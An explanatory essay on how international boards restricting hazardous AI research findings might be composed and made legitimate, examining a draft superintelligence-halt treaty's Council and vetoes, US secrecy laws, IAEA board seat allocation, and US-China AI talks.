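# Who would sit on international boards that restrict hazardous AI findings, and what would make those boards legitimate

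## What a review board for hazardous AI findings would decide

A review board for hazardous AI findings is a proposed international body that would decide how far dangerous results of AI research may spread. The proposal comes from plans for a treaty that would halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Such a treaty would limit research as well as computing power. Governments that distrust one another would want to see what the other side's researchers were doing, so researchers would have to report their work. Some of those reports would help an attacker, and sending them to every signatory would give all of them the dangerous findings.

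*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and others, would ban building AI that far exceeds human ability. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into prohibited work, which nobody may do, and controlled work, which may continue as long as governments monitor it and let the division review it. Governments would also have to set up secure channels for researchers to report accidental discoveries, and share those reports with the division, in which every party has a representative.

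Some safety research would probably fall in the controlled class, because part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, involves making models behave dangerously on purpose. The draft suggests that governments might lift the halt once alignment research has a years-long record of success, so this research has to continue during the halt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

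No international board with power over hazardous AI findings appears to exist as of October 2026, though the evidence for this is indirect. Scher and his co-authors concede that the political will for their proposed treaty is missing. Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), still treats the checking body as hypothetical and leaves its design as an open political question. The two statutes he cites as precedents for reviewing research before publication are both U.S. laws.

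### Hazardous findings, and an invented case

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His category is broad enough to include film spoilers and embarrassment. Here, "hazardous finding" refers more narrowly to a research result about AI whose disclosure could help someone cause serious harm.

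In a hypothetical case, simpler than a real one would be, a safety team learns that a cheap change to a widely available model lets it attack a common industrial controller, the small computer that opens valves and runs pumps in waterworks and factories. Three states have specialists who could work out the change on their own. A hundred states, including those three, use the controllers, and only the manufacturer can write the patch.

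Bostrom's typology distinguishes several dangers in this finding. The exact method for changing the model is a data hazard. The fact that an easy change works is an idea hazard, because a capable reader can then look for the method. Even if all the information were already published somewhere, a paper that singled out this controller would pose an attention hazard, because it would save an attacker the search for a promising target.

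A review board decides whether researchers may publish a hazardous finding, must delay or edit it, or may share it only with named recipients. Two rules for handling government secrets would shape its work. Under need-to-know, information goes only to people who require it for a stated task, whatever their rank or clearance. Under originator control, also called the third party rule, whoever supplied information must agree before anyone passes it on. The draft treaty's commentary proposes borrowing from such intelligence-sharing arrangements, and notes that the third party rule can keep information even from oversight bodies.

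### The four decisions

To decide whether to restrict a finding, a board would first need a definition of what counts as hazardous, and that definition would also affect people who never deal with the board. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a coordinator inside the US government that would collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to agencies and companies able to respond. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper complained that current definitions of a dangerous capability are too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report everything to avoid liability, or to withhold reports because they doubt that the legal protections for reporting cover them.

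The board would then have to estimate how much publication would add to existing capabilities. In the controller case, three states can already make the change, so restriction would only keep the recipe from everyone else. Restriction also carries a risk. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is worth having. A board that held a visible emergency session on industrial controllers would reveal a good deal before it made any ruling.

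The second decision is what form disclosure should take. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside evaluators working within AI companies, distinguishes four kinds of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place (with the company, the purpose and the dates), a summary, and a detailed report. For the controllers, a summary might tell operators to disconnect the devices from the internet until a patch arrives. This would give operators enough information to act without explaining how to exploit the flaw. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) drew a similar distinction for models of how AI could cause harm. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to others than its raw parameter values, which may also be more sensitive.

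Leaving out details means readers can check less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes this problem for safeguards. A high-level list of a company's protections gives evaluators only a general picture. With filter thresholds and classifier weights, they can test whether the protections hold, but a leak would help attackers get round them. Likewise, a summary would be of little use to the manufacturer in the controller case, which has to write the patch.

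So a board has to decide the form of a finding together with who receives it. Under need-to-know, the manufacturer gets the recipe, the operators get the warning, and a general with the highest clearance but no responsibility for any controllers gets neither. Every added recipient also adds a chance of a leak. Suppose, with another invented figure, that each government given the recipe has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it before the patch is ready. With three recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³, about 3 per cent. With a hundred, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63 per cent. Assuming independence may overstate the risk, since one spy service might rob several governments at once, but the risk still rises with the number of recipients.

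Originator control can instead leave too few people with access to a finding. If the laboratory's home government supplied the finding under originator control and the manufacturer is in a rival country, the board cannot send the manufacturer what it needs until that government agrees.

Someone outside the laboratory must also be able to check that the finding is true. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences, would give a confidential panel private access to material too risky to release. Material on offensive cyber capability, which would include the controller recipe, would require a full panel of five to seven people. If even confidential review is impossible, a paper that rests on the claim would not be suitable for the conference as an empirical safety paper. Independent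 checks are already scarce in open work, and secrecy would hardly make them more common. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The pilot was small and had only one coder, so the true rate could be well above zero, though it is probably below about 28 per cent.

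The last decision is when the restriction ends. O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before a capability becomes public, which treats secrecy as temporary. On that view, the controller restriction should end once the patch is in place. But the manufacturer may finish the patch in weeks while waterworks take years to install it, and a board that waits for the slowest operator may never lift the restriction. It could instead set an end date, or lift the restriction once someone else publishes the same result. The board also needs a default rule for whether the researchers can publish when members cannot agree, and on a divided board that rule may matter more than any vote.

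### Review before publication, and two American precedents

Most of these decisions would be made shortly before a paper is published. Scher lists pre-publication review among 28 mechanisms by which governments could check compliance with a ban on some AI research. High-risk organisations, meaning those with the expertise and resources to do forbidden work (his examples are OpenAI and Anthropic), would send their results to the verification authorities before publishing. The authorities would check that the work was not banned research, perhaps using automated classifiers to save time. Under a related mechanism, researchers would register their plans in advance. This would catch some problems earlier, although Scher notes that the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict. He also points out that computer scientists often develop their code in open repositories, and that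 this would have to change in high-risk fields. Otherwise, results could be online before the authorities had reviewed the paper.

Scher's reviewers check whether research complies with the draft treaty, not whether it is dangerous. The treaty restricts research that would materially advance the world toward superintelligence or undermine verification. A method for attacking one make of controller might do neither, so it could pass the review and be published. A board for hazardous findings could use the same submission channel, but it would need a wider mandate and experts in waterworks as well as experts in AI.

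Scher's first precedent, the Atomic Energy Act, makes whole subjects secret by default. The Department of Energy (*Restricted Data*) defines Restricted Data as all information on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material, or using that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified. People call the rule "born secret" because the information is secret without any official having to classify it. A private researcher who works out a weapon design has created Restricted Data, perhaps without knowing it. It is still unsettled whether the US constitution permits this. In 1979 the government went to court over an article on the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*, but it dropped the case as moot, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the doctrine.

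The statute also settles, for one country, several of the questions an international board would face. As printed in the U.S. Code under *Policy of Commission*, it requires a continuous review of what can be declassified. Defence staff may see only the data their duties require, and the head of their agency must certify that requirement. The Atomic Energy Commission (whose functions have since passed to other agencies) and the Department of Defense jointly decide whether to publish data that relate mainly to the military use of atomic weapons. If they disagree, the President decides, but an international board has no equivalent official to settle disagreements.

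The second precedent, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, starts from the opposite presumption, that a patent application proceeds normally unless an official objects. *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the section of the U.S. Code that sets out the procedure, covers even private inventions in which the government has no ownership interest. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that disclosure might harm national security, he opens the application to the defence agencies, and everyone who reads it signs a dated acknowledgement. If an agency concludes that disclosure would do harm, the Commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent. In peacetime an order lasts at most a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

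Restrictions under the act also vary in scope. The US patent office's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of order. One permits wide use of the technical data and restricts only disclosures that would be unlawful exports, another treats the contents like any other classified material, and a general order covers the rest. An inventor can petition for a permit to disclose, or to have the order changed or lifted, and the office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides. The office expects about five petitions a year to lift an order.

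Secrecy orders expire each year unless renewed, but few end. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office data, 6,155 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2023. Over the next year, officials imposed 356 new orders and rescinded 40, leaving 6,471. These figures account for the whole change, so either no order lapsed at its yearly date or the office counts lapses as rescissions. Either way, about one order in 154 ended that year. Many of these inventions may deserve secrecy, but outsiders cannot judge because, as the federation reported in a note on the 2018 figures, the government had not released its criteria. An expiry date does little to limit secrecy if the agency that requested the order also decides whether to renew it.

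Scher warns that bad actors could use some of the mechanisms he lists to suppress legitimate research. Review before publication clearly carries this risk, because a reviewer who blocks a paper seldom has to explain the decision to anyone able to assess it.

### Why the membership matters

In the controller case, each possible member would want something different. The three capable states lose little if the flaw stays secret. They know about it, they can protect their own controllers, and they keep a way into equipment abroad as long as nobody warns other countries. Each has reasons to want a patch, since it is exposed to the other two, but a board of only these three could agree on a long restriction without any member acting in bad faith.

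The other ninety-seven want the warning at once. Most would also want the recipe kept out of print until the patch is ready, because publication would give it to criminals who could never have found it themselves. A few might want the recipe to gain an attack that the three already have. They would describe the request as defensive, and the board could not easily tell whether it was.

The manufacturer needs the full details of a finding immediately, but would like the public to hear as late as possible. The laboratory wants credit for its discovery and fears blame. Participants at the risk-modelling workshop asked what would protect someone who discloses a risk before a fix exists, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* concludes that people without such protection have strong reasons to keep quiet. A laboratory has another reason not to report if its competitors sit on the board.

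If only the three states had seats, the other ninety-seven would be excluded states, meaning states that are bound or affected by a decision but have neither a seat nor full access to the information behind it. They would have to trust governments able to attack their waterworks to tell them the waterworks were safe. If all hundred had seats, the ninety-seven could outvote the three, but members would need to see enough information to vote sensibly, and each member who saw the recipe could leak it.

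## Seats and vetoes in the bodies proposed for AI

A board of three capable states might agree too easily to keep the controller flaw secret, but a board of a hundred might leak it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty in which two states make the decisions and every signatory has a representative in the division that handles restricted research. The treaty would not create a review board for hazardous findings, but governments that added one later would probably start from the treaty's seats and voting rules.

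### The Executive Council

Article III of the draft treaty sets up an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body, an international staff led by a Director-General, sits below it. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspected sites. It appoints the Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. Only Council members pay into the regular budget.

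The Council has two members and acts by consensus, so a proposal fails if either government opposes it or does not respond. Each government can also veto the technical body's decisions, which stand unless one of them objects. The veto rule is meant to let the technical staff act quickly, without waiting for both governments to reply.

If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone to change the limits on computing power, the size of the chip clusters that governments must monitor, or the boundary of restricted research. The change takes effect immediately and lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

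Scher and his co-authors give two main reasons for such a small Council. The first is that the United States and China lead AI development, so no halt would work without both. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The second is that rules are easier to change when fewer governments have to agree. They expect the Council to grow, perhaps to include states with "specific leverage over AI development", but deliberately name no candidates. Membership would depend on what each state could negotiate.

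The first reason explains why these two states need seats, but not why no other state has one. The proposal estimates that a deal between the two without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before a third country caught up, so the cooperation of other states matters a good deal. The second reason gets weaker with every new member, because under consensus each new seat brings another veto. The founders would also control admission. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, which takes effect only once the Council agrees on it, so either founder could block a candidate it regarded as the other's ally.

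The amendment article requires only consensus in the Council, although its commentary claims that major revisions need substantial support from the parties. Parties outside the Council can submit recommendations, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. A party can withdraw on twelve months' notice, but to do so it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, so few governments could credibly threaten to leave over one disputed finding.

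The draft does let other states take part in the Council's sessions. The Council may invite selected parties to join the debate and show them the sensitive information they need for it. In the controller case, it could invite the manufacturer's home government when it discusses the patch. But the Council decides whom to invite, and a government that doesn't know about the flaw cannot ask to attend.

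### The division where every party has a seat

Article VIII gives each party one representative in the Research Controls division, which separates controlled from prohibited research. The division answers questions about the boundary and can revise the definitions as the field changes. Governments, researchers and organisations can ask it to do so.

*Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an online version of the treaty, also gives each party one representative, though its institutions have different names. Its list of restricted research, which covers training methods designed for consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, is broader than the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The representatives would therefore see many more papers, and a larger share of them would presumably be harmless.

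The draft sets no voting rule or quorum for the representatives and doesn't require them to be scientists rather than diplomats. Their decisions would also be subject to the Council. Even if a hundred representatives agreed unanimously that attacks on industrial controllers belong in the restricted category, either the United States or China could cancel the change.

Article III lets the Director-General create and disband technical divisions, with no exception for the one division in which most parties have their only seat. This is probably an oversight, but it means that an official whom two governments appoint and can recall could abolish the other parties' representation.

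The authors argue at length for a small Council, but hardly at all for a universal division. They compare the division's role to that of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes everyday decisions about the limits of nuclear secrecy. That precedent helps explain the division's functions but is less useful on membership, since the agency answers to a single government. Some of those affected might not have a representative. For example, the authors suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound by the treaty without signing, much as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on nuclear weapons. Since only parties send representatives, Taiwan would have to follow the division's rulings without a seat.

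### Who may read a restricted finding

Articles VIII and IX send controlled research and reports of accidental discoveries to the Research Controls division. Read literally, they give the most dangerous documents to the body with the most members. At the leak rate assumed earlier, at least one of a hundred governments would more likely than not leak a given report. The text doesn't specify whether "the division" means the national representatives or a permanent staff who work for them. If only the staff read the reports, a leak is far less likely, but a seat in the division is worth much less.

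Article IX calls for reports to the Council to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. But Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering. The authors think each country would insist on checking compliance through its own analysts. That is plausible, but unfiltered access means the confidentiality rule in Article IX hides nothing from the only two governments on the Council.

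Article X also conflicts with originator control, which the treaty's own commentary suggests borrowing, because it has no exception for information supplied with limits on further sharing. If Germany reported the controller recipe on condition that it stay within the division, the technical body would have to break either its promise to Germany or the treaty.

| Reader | What the draft provides | What it leaves unclear |
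|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Everything the technical body receives or generates | Whether their intelligence services may use a finding for other purposes |
| Any later member of the Council | Verification reports with sensitive details held back where possible | Whether it would also get the unfiltered material, which Article X promises only to the two founders |
| Representatives in the Research Controls division | Reports of accidental discoveries, and controlled research for review | Whether they read the documents themselves, and whether they may send them home |
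| Parties invited to a Council session | Sensitive information relevant to the debate | Whether they may act on it afterwards |
| Other parties and the public | Details that the Director-General thinks necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction | Whether the Director-General could release a warning about a smaller danger |

The last row may matter most for the controller case. An attack on waterworks could kill many people without threatening humanity's survival, so the Director-General might have no authority to publish a warning. Also, the article that grants this power is about testing AI models, so it may not cover research reports. No clause requires anyone to contact the manufacturer. If the United States and China are two of the three capable states, both would have the attack method and a veto, while the only company able to write the patch might not know about the flaw.

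### The comparison with the IAEA

The commentary says that the Executive Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which predates the treaty and checks compliance with it. The slip is minor, and a footnote elsewhere in the draft correctly distinguishes the agency from the treaty. The claimed resemblance between the Council and the board is a bigger problem.

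The IAEA Board has 35 members, 22 of them elected by the agency's member states, and no state has a veto. The Council would start with two members, both unelected and each with a veto. The two bodies are similar mainly in their work, since each supervises a technical staff and has a say in appointing a Director-General for a four-year term.

The same passage also cites a better precedent, the INF and START treaties, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missiles and nuclear arsenals and each was responsible for checking the other's compliance. The Council closely resembles one of those two-party arrangements, with an international staff added. That may be a sensible design for two rivals with the most advanced AI. But because the IAEA has a larger, partly elected board, its record is weak evidence of how the Council would perform or whether other states would accept it.

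Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that the inspected state cannot refuse, although no member has yet used it. The draft treaty is modeled on that mechanism but requires consensus in the Council for each inspection. It has no rule that a member must stand aside when its own conduct is at issue, so either member could veto an inspection of itself. Without such a rule, a state on a review board could likewise vote on whether to disclose a flaw that its own spies were using.

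### How a veto works with a default rule

The effect of a veto depends on what happens after a member uses it. Suppose a review board keeps findings secret unless every member agrees to release them. One of the three capable states has been using the controller flaw to spy on foreign waterworks, so it votes against disclosure. The finding stays secret and the waterworks stay exposed, and the objecting state doesn't have to persuade anyone. It could also demand a concession on an unrelated matter, such as chip exports, in return for its vote.

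If the board publishes findings unless every member agrees to restrict them, any one member can force publication. A state that wants a hazardous recipe but can't discover it alone could veto the restriction, and the recipe would then reach criminals as well as that state.

Vetoes block more decisions as a board grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to any proposal. If release needs unanimous consent, a board of two would release 81 per cent (0.9²) of the findings it considers, and a board of 35 about 2.5 per cent (0.9³⁵). If findings are published unless the board unanimously agrees to restrict them, the board of 35 would restrict only about 2.5 per cent. On a large board where every member has a veto, the default therefore decides almost every case. Real governments vote in blocs, which would soften the effect, though probably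 not enough to make a board of that size workable.

The draft treaty contains no default rule for individual findings, but its voting rules favour whatever restrictions are already in force. The authors present this as a strength, since one government under commercial pressure could not relax the rules without the other's consent. But the same requirement makes the rules hard to tighten. A new kind of hazardous finding will often fall outside the existing categories, and a single Council member can block adding it.

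Emergency powers would help only temporarily. Suppose the Director-General restricts the controller recipe on the day the laboratory reports it, and the manufacturer needs six weeks to write a patch. The restriction lapses after thirty days unless both members approve an extension. A member that wanted the recipe published could decline to vote, and the researchers would be free to publish it twelve days before the patch was ready. If the restriction continued until the Council agreed to lift it, the same member could keep the recipe secret for years.

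A board could set different defaults for different parts of a finding. It could send operators a warning unless every member objected, and keep the instructions for an attack secret unless a large majority voted to release them. No single state could then suppress the warning or force the release of the instructions. Some members would still object, because even a vague warning can tell an attacker where to look, and a state spying on waterworks through their controllers would lose its access once operators disconnected them.

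Another option is to drop the veto altogether. With a two-thirds rule, a board of 35 would need 24 votes to act, and no single member could block a decision. But it would be harder to get powerful states to join. Scher and his co-authors expect such states to sign only if the treaty serves their security and economic interests, and a government may well refuse to submit its laboratories' findings to a board that can outvote it. The United States and China would arguably not join without vetoes. Even so, they could have a veto over inspections or new research bans without having one over whether a waterworks receives a warning.

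### Designs without a veto

Other proposals and existing bodies avoid the veto problem, mostly because they have no power to restrict anything. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and colleagues surveyed four possible kinds of institution. A commission would build scientific consensus on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. A governance organisation would set international standards and might monitor compliance. A collaborative would develop advanced AI and spread access to it. A joint safety project would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models.

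The survey is organised around what each institution would do, so it gives limited guidance on who should hold the seats. None of the four institutions is a board for reviewing publications. Such a board would fit most naturally within the governance organisation, the only one of the four that would write and check rules. The safety project might need one soonest, because its researchers would have access to the most capable models and would be likely to produce hazardous findings.

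The existing network of national AI safety institutes is much looser. It began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests of AI models, but they cannot bind one another by vote. If the British institute found the controller flaw, the other members could not stop it from warning the manufacturer or from publishing too much. China is not a member, so the network lacks one of the two countries that Scher and his co-authors consider indispensable.

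The United Nations has gone furthest toward a widely representative body. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

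The panel's nationality limit caps any one country at 5 per cent of the seats, whereas the United States and China would each begin with half of the Executive Council. Governments could accept that limit because the panel only summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field, and its annual report may not prescribe policy. It has no authority to hold back a finding and would rarely need to see a secret one. The United States voted against even this panel, which suggests that a similar body with power over American laboratories would face far stronger resistance. China has proposed a separate international organisation for AI cooperation.

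### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States, the two governments that would sit on the Executive Council, have begun talks on AI. Their teams discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led this first round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed on a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

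Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use it to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said a day later that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

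UDN reported that the next round was due on 27 November and that officials were preparing it through the channels they use for trade. The two presidents also expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The public accounts describe no joint council, no vote and no procedure for reviewing research. The alert channel comes closest to covering hazardous findings, but it is for incidents, so a laboratory that discovered the controller flaw before anyone exploited it would have no incident to report. The exchange on testing could bring in sensitive material sooner, because testers might compare methods for drawing dangerous capabilities out of a model. In either case, only two governments would receive the information, and a waterworks in Kenya or Brazil would depend on one of them to pass on a warning.

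Relations outside the dialogue are also strained. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reported that two Chinese ministries objected. VOA reported that Trump, in Shenzhen, restated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Scher and his co-authors describe a hypothetical path from talks like these to their treaty. The second stage of this path includes secure communication between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, much like the new alert channel. In that stage the two governments also exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, leaving out model weights and algorithms. No such exchange appears in the public accounts of the dialogue. The treaty, with its Council and vetoes, comes in the fourth of six stages.

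## Seats for technically advanced states: the IAEA Board and the OPCW Executive Council

The draft treaty would give both seats on its Council to the countries that lead in AI. The IAEA has reserved Board seats for technical leaders since 1957, but elected members now outnumber them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, reserves seats for states with large chemical industries, but those states must still stand for election. The designers of a board for hazardous AI findings would have to decide, as the founders of both bodies did, how much extra say a state should get for its technical ability in the hazardous field.

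### How the IAEA fills its 35 seats

The IAEA's members, which numbered 182 by September 2026 according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026), all meet once a year in the General Conference. The Board of Governors meets five times a year and prepares many of the decisions that the Conference formally takes. In *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development*, Fyhr (2024) argues that this makes the Board by far the more important body in practice.

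Thirteen of the IAEA Board's seats are designated seats, which the outgoing Board fills for one year at a time. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) records the latest round, in June 2026. The Board first designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, which includes producing source materials such as uranium. The agency's Statute divides the world into eight areas, and the Board then designates the most advanced member from each area that has none of the ten, which adds three more. These three seats are probably for Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific, but *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history drawn from the agency's archives, notes that the Board has not specified which of the thirteen are the area seats since 1957.

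The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, eleven each September, and a state that has just served cannot stand again immediately. Twenty of the seats belong to particular areas, and two move between neighbouring areas. In September 2026 the Conference chose Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026). The Conference usually has little left to decide by the vote, because each area group agrees beforehand whose turn it is.

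The seat numbers in the table come from the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), which counts a share of a floating seat as a third. The membership figures come from a draft list in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997). Membership has grown considerably since then, but the seats have not changed.

| Area | Designated | Elected | Total | Member states, 1997 | States per seat |
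|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Far East | 2 | 1⅓ | 3⅓ | 7 | 2.1 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 | 8 | 23 | 2.9 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 1⅔ | 2⅔ | 8 | 3.0 |
| Latin America | 1 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 1 | 2⅔ | 3⅔ | 18 | 4.9 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Africa | 1 | 4⅓ | 5⅓ | 27 | 5.1 |
| All | 13 | 22 | 35 | 125 | 3.6 |

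Much of the inequality comes from the designated seats. Without them, Western Europe would have had about 5.8 states per seat, close to Africa's 6.2.

The Statute doesn't define "most advanced", and several attempts to do so have failed. In 1989 three assessors, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, drew up a scoring scheme, which Belgium circulated again in 1995. The assessors would give each country a mark of up to seven under each of seven headings and multiply each mark by a weight. Nuclear power and the fuel cycle had a weight of seven each, safety and research five each, international collaboration and other uses such as medicine three each, and uranium mining one. The maximum score is 217 (7 × 31). Full marks in uranium mining alone would give a country 7 points, while full marks in nuclear power alone would give it 49. The guidelines also treat small differences in the total as ties. This is sensible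 as measurement, but it doesn't help settle disputes over seats, which are always about the small gap between the last state to get a seat and the first to miss out.

The consultative group that looked at this scheme in 1995 could not agree on it, or on a rival list from the Philippine nuclear research institute. It kept the existing practice of designating members in alphabetical order, presumably because that order does not rank states. By 1997 a group of experts had a longer list of indicators, ranging from reactors to patents and researchers with doctorates. Most states found the indicators acceptable but disagreed about how much each should count. The Board's chairman suggested using the list as a guideline and doubted that agreement on the weights was possible.

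In practice some states seem to take turns. Brazil held Latin America's designated seat in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973, and each time the other country had an elected seat. The switches are unlikely to reflect changes in which country was more technically advanced.

### The twelve states that wrote the rules

The distinction between designated and elected seats goes back to a working group of twelve states that met in Washington in the first half of 1956: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They started from an American draft that proposed a board of sixteen seats. Five would go to the most important contributors of nuclear material and technical help, five to other leading producers and contributors, and six to states elected by the General Conference.

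Forty governments outside the group commented on the draft. Burma feared that a few countries would gain a monopoly. Denmark objected to "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status", and Israel found the method tortuous. Egypt suggested that any state claiming a seat for its superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. This was a reasonable request, but the later scoring schemes showed that it was very hard to meet.

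India was the group's harshest critic. Its delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, whose uranium came from the Congo, answered that producers should have guaranteed seats because there would be no agency without them.

The compromise was a Board of 23. Ten seats went to the most advanced states, five chosen worldwide and five by area. Two went to uranium producers, one went to a supplier of technical assistance, and the General Conference elected the remaining ten. Eleven of the twelve negotiators sat on the first Board, all in designated seats, including India as the most advanced state in South Asia. The Statute named the twelfth, Belgium, among the four producers that would rotate through the two producer seats. Some of these countries would have qualified under almost any definition,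 so this does not prove that the twelve wrote the criteria to suit themselves. But the membership of a drafting group probably predicts well who will hold the permanent seats, so states that care about an AI board would benefit from joining the negotiations early.

The twelve had agreed to defend their text when 86 states met in New York that autumn to adopt the Statute, and it survived. The Philippines proposed making the producer and supplier seats elected but did not insist on a vote. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked unsuccessfully for two guaranteed elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area.

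According to South Africa, the negotiators had an unwritten understanding that one of the three floating seats would go to that area anyway. Morocco stood for one in the first election in 1957 and lost. In 1961 the General Conference adopted an amendment to give the area more seats, but at the same session it again failed to elect the African candidate. Britain then proposed inviting two African states to attend with every right except a vote. Some governors called this second-class membership, but Ghana and Tunisia accepted. Not all governments had considered themselves bound by the understanding, and such understandings are hard to enforce in a secret ballot. If an AI board is meant to have members from every region, its treaty should specify the number of seats for each.

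### Why China's seat took one meeting and Africa's took decades

The 1961 amendment, which took effect in 1963, added two elected seats and brought the Board to 25. The Board itself still designated 13 members, one more than the General Conference elected.

The Board's composition changed because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and required all states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material has gone into weapons. Those states wanted more influence over the body that would inspect them. A committee of the whole Board spent a year considering how to change its membership and ended with eight competing proposals. Pakistan wanted permanent seats for nuclear-weapon states alone, while Belgium wanted to count installed generating capacity when allocating seats. The General Conference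 settled the matter in 1970 by a vote of 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions. From 1973 the Board had 34 members, 12 designated and 22 elected, and no special seats for producers and suppliers.

In 1977 five states asked for five more elected seats on the Board, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa then had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23 per cent, but 15 per cent of the seats. A year later the five states reduced the request to one extra seat for each area, but still did not get it. The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board would be efficient. The General Conference asked for further consultations nearly every year until the 1990s.

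Meanwhile, in 1984, the Board agreed to add a designated seat for China, and Mayhew writes that it did so "unanimously and even without any discussion". China sat on the Board from that year, although the amendment did not formally take effect until 1990. Canada then questioned whether it was proper to reopen the subject of elected seats so soon after the Board had added a designated one.

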